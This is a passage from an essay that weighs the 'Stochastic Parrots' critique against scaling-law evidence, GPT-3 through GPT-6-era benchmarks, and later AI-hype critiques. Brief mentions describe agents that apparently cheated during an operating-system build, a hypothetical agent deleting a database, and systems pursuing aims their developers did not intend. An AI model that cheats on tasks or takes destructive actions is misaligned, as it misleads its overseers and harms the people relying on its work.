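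One passage of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes the field backing off from ever larger models "as we advocate", but the conclusion only asks researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". The paper does not call for a ban. It closes by asking whether the field, or the public, needs larger models at all, and someone who expected scale to work very well could still answer no. But it also asks researchers to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which requires some estimate of the benefits. The paper has pages on the downsides and very little on what a much larger model might be good for. If it underestimates those benefits, its advice is weaker, even if every downside it lists is real.

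### Did they deny that scale works?

Bender and colleagues did not dispute that larger models do better on tests. They reported that an earlier kind of neural network had gained little from extra parameters, whereas Transformers, the design behind BERT and GPT-3, "continuously benefit from larger architectures and larger quantities of data". They noted that language models, once used to help speech recognizers choose between candidate sentences, were now summarizing texts and answering questions. They expected developers to keep building larger models for as long as size and performance rose together, and they never said that the gains were about to stop.

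The opposite reading comes from the paper's vocabulary. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls summarizing and answering questions "apparently meaning-manipulating tasks", describes success on tests as cheating, and dismisses talk of the models' abilities as "hype". A reader who takes "understanding" to mean whatever lets a person handle a new question will read "no actual language understanding" as a claim about what the models can't do, and will expect larger ones to have the same limits. A philosopher may read it as a claim about what the models lack internally, which better scores wouldn't refute. The paper encouraged both readings by offering failures on altered tests as proof.

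Their examples also suggest that they weren't picturing very capable systems. Their example of "dangerous knowledge" someone might seek from a model was advice on avoiding tax, and they assumed the user would know the answer was not credible and would use it only as a clue for further searching. None of the harms they listed involves a model that gives good technical advice. They accepted that scores would probably keep rising with model size but denied that this was progress towards understanding, and they wrote almost nothing about what the rising scores might mean in practice.

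Bender has since gone further. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Perhaps she meant that nothing in the system is designed to make its output true. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong and conflicts with the 2021 paper, because random answers would not improve as a model grew.

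### Goldberg's objection that size is beside the point

The best-known early criticism came from Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language and who had read a draft and endorsed most of the final version. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) argued that none of the concerns was about size. He argued that a small model can waste energy, and that Switch-C, the largest model listed in *Stochastic Parrots*, was more efficient than some smaller ones. A small model can also learn from bad data and produce racist text. He feared that the title would lead journalists and regulators to treat small models as safe. He did not dispute the parrot claim, and wrote that smaller models "are also stochastic parrots".

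Gebru answered on social media that the paper counted training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that it had then shown only that a large dataset is not enough to ensure quality or diversity, and had given no reason to think that a dataset could be too large. This was not quite right, because documentation debt is such a reason, at least for people with a limited budget, and the paper also cited a study in which larger models revealed personal data more readily than smaller ones. One commenter on Goldberg's post added that researchers could probably work out by brute force how a model with 100 parameters operates, but that this is hopeless for GPT-3. Still, in most of these cases size only makes an existing problem harder to manage, and an enormous but well-documented dataset would escape much of the criticism.

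Goldberg also complained that the authors had taken a political position without admitting it. He wrote that they wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be, and that a model reflecting language as people actually use it is at least as legitimate. A system for detecting abuse has to recognize slurs. Historians may want a model that keeps the prejudices of its training texts, and novelists write offensive dialogue.

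Several commenters said Goldberg was attacking something the paper didn't say. The passages he objected to describe what might follow if somebody publishes a model's biased text, and they don't require every model to be free of slurs. The passage on "twink" supports the commenters, since it criticizes crude word filters and favors training data that includes people reclaiming slurs. The paper also calls building a product around shifting ideas of acceptable behavior "necessarily political", so it doesn't hide the politics entirely. In April 2021 Goldberg clarified that he had never claimed that web text represents the world, only that a model of Reddit might reasonably reflect Reddit. He agreed that existing models exaggerated common patterns in their data and that developers should fix this.

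A later commenter objected, on more practical grounds, that small datasets tend to leave out small groups. For example, a German credit dataset that researchers often use to study fairness has only 1,000 entries, so it can hardly represent the country's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. The commenter added that people who select data by hand bring in their own prejudices. The paper does not address either point.

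### How the authors read it in 2026

The phrase has since spread well beyond the paper. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal describes how the researcher David Manheim complained that people repeat "stochastic parrot" without specifying an argument, then wrote a paper to sort out the arguments they might have in mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio sympathized with the metaphor but noticed in *On Flocks* that many people stop listening once they hear it. In October 2026 he returned to the original passage in *🎯🦜*. His close reading of what he called "an increasingly contested analogy" often draws on an account that Mitchell had published in March.

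In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Mitchell uses the phrase to name the mistake of concluding that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. Mitchell is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. The 2021 definition also went beyond warning against this reasoning and made claims about how language models work, including that they work without reference to meaning.

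In June, Bender also told IEEE Spectrum that the phrase had only ever referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, not to all AI, according to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026). This fits the paper's definition, which covers only language models. The emphasis of her own summaries of the paper has shifted, though. In slides from 2025, she listed its concerns as environmental and financial costs, badly documented data, and text that can mislead people or reproduce oppression. She omitted the argument about misdirected research, the one that depends most on the models' lack of understanding.

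Bender has not restricted the claim to the pure language models of 2021. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said of today's chatbots that readers imagine a mind behind the text and that no such mind exists. She mentioned that companies had hired people to write dialogues and possible answers for these systems, but did not treat this as a reason to think differently about them. The old footnote about steering a model's output also suggests that the claim covers chatbots, since the authors would probably have seen much of post-training as more steering. Better performance would not change her mind either. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie wrote that even "the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. No test score could refute that position, and for the same reason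 it cannot be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

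## The bet that larger models would keep improving

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. This gave the people building larger models a way to estimate the next one's error. The researchers had trained models at OpenAI ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the curve was so regular that they expected it to continue well beyond the largest of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, tested that expectation.

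### The scaling law

The error in question, called the loss, is the measure from the "mud" example, averaged over a large body of text the model has not seen. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Kaplan and colleagues found that if a model has all the data and computing it can use, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

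Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their measurements. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5%. Similar formulas held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and computing, with an exponent of 0.050. The details of a network's design mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

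GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. For that step the law gives:

L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The loss should therefore fall by about 30%, from roughly 2.30 to 1.60. A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means about 20%.

The scaling law made a real forecast about loss, but it did not cover arithmetic, translation or jokes. The loss is an average over every token, and predicting most tokens in ordinary text depends on spelling, grammar and stock phrases. Very few depend on adding two numbers correctly, so a model could learn to add while its loss hardly moved. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, comparing the loss to the growth of an economy, which is smooth overall even though many different technologies contribute to it. They wrote that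 researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. In January 2020, someone who trusted the law completely could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite well without knowing what GPT-3 would be able to do.

The power law has diminishing returns, and the loss can never reach zero because nobody's next word is fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one trend had to break by then. They had no theory explaining why any of the formulas worked.

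### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). They used few-shot testing, which usually meant placing 10 to 100 solved examples in the model's input before a new problem, rather than fine-tuning the model for each task. The model's parameters don't change during this testing, so any benefit from the examples comes from having them in the input.

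Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with model size, and it rose faster when models were given a few examples than when they were given none. Larger models evidently made better use of the examples.

| Few-shot test | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, an earlier system that could search documents |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, the best earlier result |
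| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, the average applicant |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | About half, for the model with 13 billion parameters |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | Under 10%, for the same smaller model |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 77.7% | 84.6%, the best fine-tuned model; 94.0%, people |

The LAMBADA result was evidence against other researchers' conclusion that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". They had noticed that doubling the size of a model had recently gained only 1.5% on that test.

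Arithmetic ability did not rise smoothly with model size. The second-largest model did poorly on almost all of the arithmetic, while the largest did well on the easier problems. Bender and Koller had argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. GPT-3's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation. Still, its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit numbers and 10% on five-digit numbers, which suggests that it had not mastered addition.

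None of the eight models could spell a word backwards. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Its training data contained some test questions, including 132 from an older pronoun test, but leaving out the suspect questions lowered its score on that test by only 2.6%.

Brown and colleagues were also less confident about scale than their results might suggest. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction" (training on text prediction alone) "is likely to hit limits", and that developers would probably have to add something else. They suggested learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images.

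All this was public well before the parrots paper appeared. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarized a discussion held a few months after GPT-3's release, in which several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described GPT-3's ability to take up new tasks as "surprising behavior" that the much smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked.

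### Why predicting text might require intelligence

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in the months after GPT-3's announcement, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest argument for building larger models. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that keeps improving as it grows, they need only train larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

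Branwen asked what a model has to learn at each stage of training. He measured error in bits per character, the same kind of loss counted letter by letter. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to guess a character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7 on the same task.

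The later gains are tiny and hard to achieve. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things," a model that has learned which pronoun goes with "Janelle" beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or that ice cream stays frozen in a freezer, improves the average even less. By this argument, the small remaining gap between a good model and a person consists largely of passages where predicting the next word takes common sense or reasoning, so a model can close the gap only by doing whatever those passages require.

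Branwen argued that a large model does memorize at first, because memorizing is easier. A table of sums works for a small collection of text, but the table has to grow with the collection, until a general procedure for addition takes up less room and predicts better. Bender and Koller had thought that their octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, but Branwen claimed that having so many cases pushes a learner from memorizing towards rules.

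The argument does not show that the octopus would grasp meaning as Bender and Koller define it. Branwen thought that a perfect predictor would have to understand, but a reader can reject that and still accept that it would be extremely capable. The more serious weakness is that the argument shows a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training could produce such a model. Training might require more text than exists, or a model too large to build. Branwen wrote that for this reason the argument had never convinced him by itself. He changed his mind because GPT-3's loss stayed on the curve at a size where he had expected the gains to be fading.

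He overstated how much the loss had fallen, though. He wrote in the essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure seems to use base-2 logarithms and the second natural logarithms. In the same unit, the loss fell by about 25%, close to what the scaling law predicts. The error doesn't affect his main point that the loss was still following the same trend as models grew.

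Branwen did not know what a future model whose loss was another 30% lower would be able to do either, and he said he knew of nobody who did. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race because the idea of scaling was so unpopular, but by March 2022 at least three companies had trained larger models.

### Believers and doubters

In the essay, the believers are a small group that includes Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI and a few much older enthusiasts, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that affordable hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s. Amodei, who also co-wrote the scaling law paper, is the clearest link to AI safety. Kaplan and colleagues also thanked Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah, who all worked on the risks of advanced AI, for comments on their draft. They had seen the evidence early, though the acknowledgment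 doesn't show that they agreed with the paper.

Other people who worried about AI risk did not share this belief in scale. Branwen, who took the risks very seriously, had dismissed the scaling enthusiasts as numerologists when he first met the idea around 2004, and admitted in 2020 that "I was wrong and they were right". He described DeepMind, which had its own safety researchers, as holding the weak scaling hypothesis: general intelligence would need large models, but researchers would first have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much as evolution had assembled the parts of the brain. Branwen was an outsider, but his reading fits DeepMind's record up to then, and it makes belief in scale hard to treat as a shared view among people concerned with safety. Most of the believers worked at one company, which had staked its future on scaling.

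### The critics' alternative

Bender and colleagues instead favored smaller, documented datasets and "research directions beyond ever larger language models". They expected these to advance language understanding more than the next increase in size would.

This bet is hard to judge because only one side gave numbers. In 2021, OpenAI's scaling law offered a rough estimate of what the field would lose by building smaller models. The critics didn't estimate that loss, or how much a given amount of effort on careful data would improve a model. They didn't have to, since much of their case concerned who gets harmed. Some later findings did support them, at least in part.

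### Chinchilla and the models that were too big

One of these came from DeepMind, which had by then started training very large models. Its researchers wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount who doubles one must halve the other. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computing to make models larger, and had written, "Big models may be more important than big data."

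*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the computing, the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues calls for a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times the data, while the newer one calls for 10 times as much of each. Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team trained its models. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team mostly used one long schedule, so the loss partway through was a poor guide to what a shorter run would have achieved.

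DeepMind's researchers checked their rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it with the same amount of computing as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests.

A year after Bender and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, DeepMind showed that the largest ones were, at least for the amount of text they had been trained on. Companies had used their computing power inefficiently by competing over parameter counts. This finding supports the critics, but it is also awkward for them, because the remedy was to collect far more text. They had warned against that practice, and it made the problem of undocumented data worse. If "size" includes training data, as Gebru had insisted to Goldberg, Chinchilla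 was larger than Gopher in that respect.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some researchers looked for tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presented 11 datasets of such tasks from a public contest with cash prizes. In some, larger models repeated a memorized phrase when they were told to change it. In others, they picked up a misleading pattern from the examples in the input. In one dataset, models had to judge whether taking a bet had been a good decision. The sensible bets in the examples all won and the foolish ones all lost, so larger models learned to judge by the outcome and failed when a good bet lost.

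This supports the critics' suspicion that some success comes from superficial cues, and that larger models may be better at finding them. But the results were a poor forecast of how still larger models would perform. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested such models on the contest's tasks and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven. With one worked example in the input, the decline disappeared on all eleven. McKenzie accepted that trends could reverse in this way, and sensibly concluded that scaling trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than people had thought. That caution applies to predictions of improvement as well as decline.

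Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, in four families of models with up to 405 billion parameters. On these problems, the smaller models in the Llama family got 48–68% right and the larger ones 41–54%. But the problems were chosen because they showed this pattern, so the size of the gap isn't very informative. They made up about 4% to 11% of the benchmarks they came from. Asking for brief answers could put the larger models ahead again, so overly long answers are a likelier cause than a lack of ability.

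### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Small models have also become much better than the scaling law alone would suggest. One way to improve them is to train them for longer than is most efficient. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model at 60% of the most efficient size needs only about 20% more computing to reach the same loss, and they noted that a smaller model is useful when the cost of running it matters. Another way is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Brown and colleagues had proposed distilling GPT-3, reasoning that a model with so many skills contains far more than any one task needs.

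Companies seldom disclose the size of their models, but prices give some idea of how far this has gone. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had matched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Sol is a distilled model, or even a small one.

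The critics were right that a useful system need not be enormous. But a distilled model needs a large model to imitate, and a small model trained for longer needs more text. The critics recommended neither method, and neither shows that the field could have skipped the large models.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

No single benchmark can follow progress for long, because models reach the top of it. Epoch AI (2025), a research organization that tracks trends in AI, therefore stitches many benchmarks together into its Capabilities Index, and can compare models whose training computing differs by a factor of 100,000. These are some of the leading scores:

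| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The last figure is from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch revises the scores as it adds tests, so they shift by a point or so between editions. The scale has no natural unit, so a model that scores 166 is not a third more capable than one that scores 126. The index can still show the pace of improvement. Scores rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

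In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. High test scores evidently don't guarantee reliable work. Even so, people who bet in 2020 that the systems would keep gaining general abilities were clearly right.

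### How much of this was size?

It is harder to say whether the people who made this bet won it because models got larger. In 2020, OpenAI could plot the performance of eight models of one design against their parameter counts. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models of 2026 can do the same for those models, which also differ from GPT-3 in much more than size.

The biggest change came in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Such models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer, through post-training that rewards correct solutions. This requires more inference compute, the computing used to answer each question. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the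 acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and the companies' growing interest in reinforcement learning.

The two rates make it implausible that size alone produced the recent gains, but it would be wrong to conclude that size accounts for 6 of the 14 points and reasoning for the other 8. Models without reasoning also go through post-training, and their progress may have slowed partly because developers had moved their best people and most of their computing power elsewhere.

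Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had found that extra compute improved models more in post-training than in further pre-training, the text prediction stage. Epoch did not think scaling had ended, and expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI has not published a figure that would settle whether it did, but its *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

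Developers also improve the software around a model. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the program its models use to operate a computer. The company reported that Astra with the new software finished tasks on one benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had with the old software. That figure does not separate the model's share of the gain from the software's.

Extra thinking time can also hurt performance, much as extra parameters did in the contest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned.

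The strictest version of the bet, that text prediction alone would suffice if the models were large enough, has not had a fair test, because developers stopped relying on text prediction alone and turned to the additions that Brown and colleagues had named in 2020. Some of these are closer to what the critics wanted than a scrape of the web is, since post-training uses examples that people have written or selected for a purpose. But developers apply them to models already trained on an enormous amount of text, and companies can scale up most of these additions too. The bet was still a far better guide to where to invest than the advice to look elsewhere.

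It is uncertain whether the pace will last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear shortage of algorithms, computing or data that would slow progress in the following twelve months. METR had changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

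## The later critiques of AI hype, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, critics of AI focused less on research papers and more on products. "AI hype critique" is a loose name for work arguing that these products do less than their sellers claim, often to the sellers' benefit. It covers several independent claims, which have aged very differently. For example, a state government can buy broken software even if chatbots are excellent. Excellent chatbots might still change the economy slowly, and neither possibility would make AI as a whole a fraud.

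### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that other critics were too willing to believe sellers' claims that their software worked. Ethics guidelines, fairness research and proposed rights to an explanation were mostly based on that assumption. Auditors of hiring software, for example, checked whether it selected enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it could pick good employees at all. Raji and colleagues thought this question should come first, because weighing a product's benefits against its harms makes sense only if it works, and a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

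They borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who used it for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. One example was the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a company that supposedly swayed voters with personality profiles, although its scores were barely better than chance. The parrots paper's own warning about extremists using GPT-3 came close to criti-hype by this standard, because it depended on the model producing fluent text.

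Raji and colleagues drew their evidence from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm, and sorted them into four groups.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Software that claims to detect "criminality" in a face |
| The engineering is bad | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of the records as faulty |
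| The system fails in use | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year |
| The seller misleads the buyer | ScaleFactor's "AI" accounting, which human accountants mostly did by hand |

Some of these failures seriously harmed people. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for others. The company classed 97% of some 58,000 tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began canceling visas without getting an expert opinion on the method.

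Raji and colleagues pointed out that existing law covers much of this. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about a product without a theory of intelligence or proof that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

The paper drew its cases from a list of things that had gone wrong, so they can't show how often AI products fail, and its opening statement that deployed systems "often do not work" is stronger than its evidence. For the products it describes, though, the argument has held up well. A better language model won't make it possible to identify criminals from their faces or to recover accurate records of crimes that nobody reported. The argument is weaker for language models themselves. In one of the paper's few relevant examples, Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of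 things *not* to do, and better models can fix that kind of error.

The paper also called the fear of losing control of highly intelligent systems "extremely premature", arguing that AI cannot work too well before it works at all. This misreads the fear, because a highly capable system that pursued aims its developers did not intend would itself be a failure of functionality.

### Snake oil and the reliability of agents

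Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had popularized "snake oil" as a name for AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise. In September 2024, he and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, published *AI Snake Oil*. The book distinguishes predictive AI, which scores people on what they will do, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. It is much more critical of predictive AI. A court may want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but that depends on chance and on circumstances missing from any dataset. The book treats generative AI as a real advance that companies oversell and people misuse.

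Because of this distinction, the progress described so far leaves much of the book's criticism intact. GPT-6 Astra's success at writing computer programs is weak evidence about whether AI can predict a stranger's future. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the snake oil project as a criticism of dubious applications "deployed here and now", which also fits the earlier work of Raji and colleagues.

Narayanan and Kapoor also lead a team that evaluates agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their co-authors proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind accuracy. An agent that handles nine requests perfectly and deletes a database on the tenth has a high average score, but few people would let it work unsupervised.

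Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also kept checking companies' claims. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's statement that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not reported whether the agents copied existing code, although simple operating systems are common student projects and easy to find online. In an earlier run, the agents had appeared to cheat. Despite criticizing the demonstration, the researchers still accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

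### Slow change, however capable the models

The argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) depends much less on what models can't do. They called it a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argued against treating AI as something like a new species.

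Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what to do with it, and then organizations and laws adapt. Better models mainly speed up the first stage. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program still has to fit the program into its routines, train doctors to use it and settle who is liable for its errors.

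AI as Normal Technology argued in September 2025 that neither the disappointing launch of GPT-5 nor a future breakthrough should be treated as evidence for or against its thesis. It offered figures on use instead. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11% to 12% in a year.

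Radiology is a longer-running example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to an article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the claim.

The figure for reasoning models also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can fall. GPT-5 switched to a reasoning model automatically when a question seemed to need one, and the same essay reported that use of these models rose dramatically. This one design decision changed how millions of people used AI. Institutions such as hospitals and courts change more slowly, but some obstacles to adoption lie outside institutions.

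It is also unclear what would refute the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor called its core "a very weak claim" that many readers found almost tautological. When pressed to describe 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, which can at least be checked. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those predictions are about ability, so tests could refute them even if adoption is slow.

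The biggest exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 guide argued that this would not overcome the obstacles outside the technology, and admitted only in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main argument. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. In August the newsletter reported two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", and whether that changes matters more to the thesis than it would have in 2021.

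The argument that AI will spread slowly is also weaker for misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because criminals can adopt a new hacking tool without waiting for a company to reorganize. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labor market but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build defenses throughout society, partly because they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. Their preference isn't based on the idea that AI will spread slowly.

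None of this counts against the older ethical criticisms. A law scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, noted that its argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or environmental damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject being called skeptics, and they expect larger effects on work than many economists do.

### AI as a con

*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, opens by calling AI a scam that companies are selling to fill certain people's pockets, as quoted in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). It argues that the systems are not intelligent, make more errors than their makers admit and rely on thousands of remote workers to seem automatic. Hanna worked with Gebru at Google, resigned after Gebru's exit and became director of research at DAIR.

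Much of the case concerns the word "AI". Another passage of the book, quoted in Voices of VR (2026), calls it "a marketing term" for technologies that have little in common. Bender told National Geographic more bluntly that companies use it to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). The objection has force because a public official impressed by a chatbot may be readier to buy a program for detecting benefit fraud if both are called AI, even though the two may share almost no technology. Raji and colleagues' cases suggest what harm such a purchase can do.

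In the El País interview, Bender also attacked the goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do everything a person can do, at least as well. She said that good engineering begins by specifying what to build, and that nobody can test how good something is at everything. This is a sound complaint about the goal as a specification, but it doesn't show that models lack any particular ability or that they aren't gaining new ones.

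The charge of fraud is harder to sustain. A product can be useful and still be sold with exaggerated claims. Bender's remarks to El País were more careful than the book's title. She said it was "not so clear" that the technology always improves productivity, which is true but doesn't amount to an accusation of fraud. She also thought that some investors were true believers and others were hedging their bets. Investors who sincerely believe in what they are funding are not committing fraud, though they may be badly wrong.

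Bender and Hanna extend the argument to people who fear AI. They say that "boosters", who expect AI to solve our problems, and "doomers", who expect it to kill us, are two sides of one coin because both regard powerful AI as inevitable. In May 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to mocking a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Boosters and doomers do agree that AI could become very powerful, and companies may benefit when people believe it, but neither fact shows that they are wrong. The claim about inevitability also doesn't fit some doomers. Hanna told El País that some had talked of bombing data centers, and people who want to stop a technology by force evidently think it can be stopped.

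Bender made the same case in her interview with El Español. She called talk of all-powerful machines a fantasy that helps companies sell their products, and said that people should be able to reply "it's not true" when a company claims that a machine can do someone's job. She wanted laws aimed at the companies, covering privacy, fraud, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centers. Those proposals would make sense even if she were wrong about the models. The German technology magazine t3n (2026) reported that Gebru and Bender were warning against headlines that described language models as close to superintelligence.

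### Has AI replaced jobs or made them worse?

*The AI Con* also predicts that AI will not replace people's jobs but will make them worse. Software engineering is a good test of this, because the models are strongest there and few regulations slow their use. In June 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* collected evidence on this.

| Evidence | Finding | Reason for caution |
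|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices in New York, with a box to check if AI played a part | One company checked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers | Companies fill in the form themselves |
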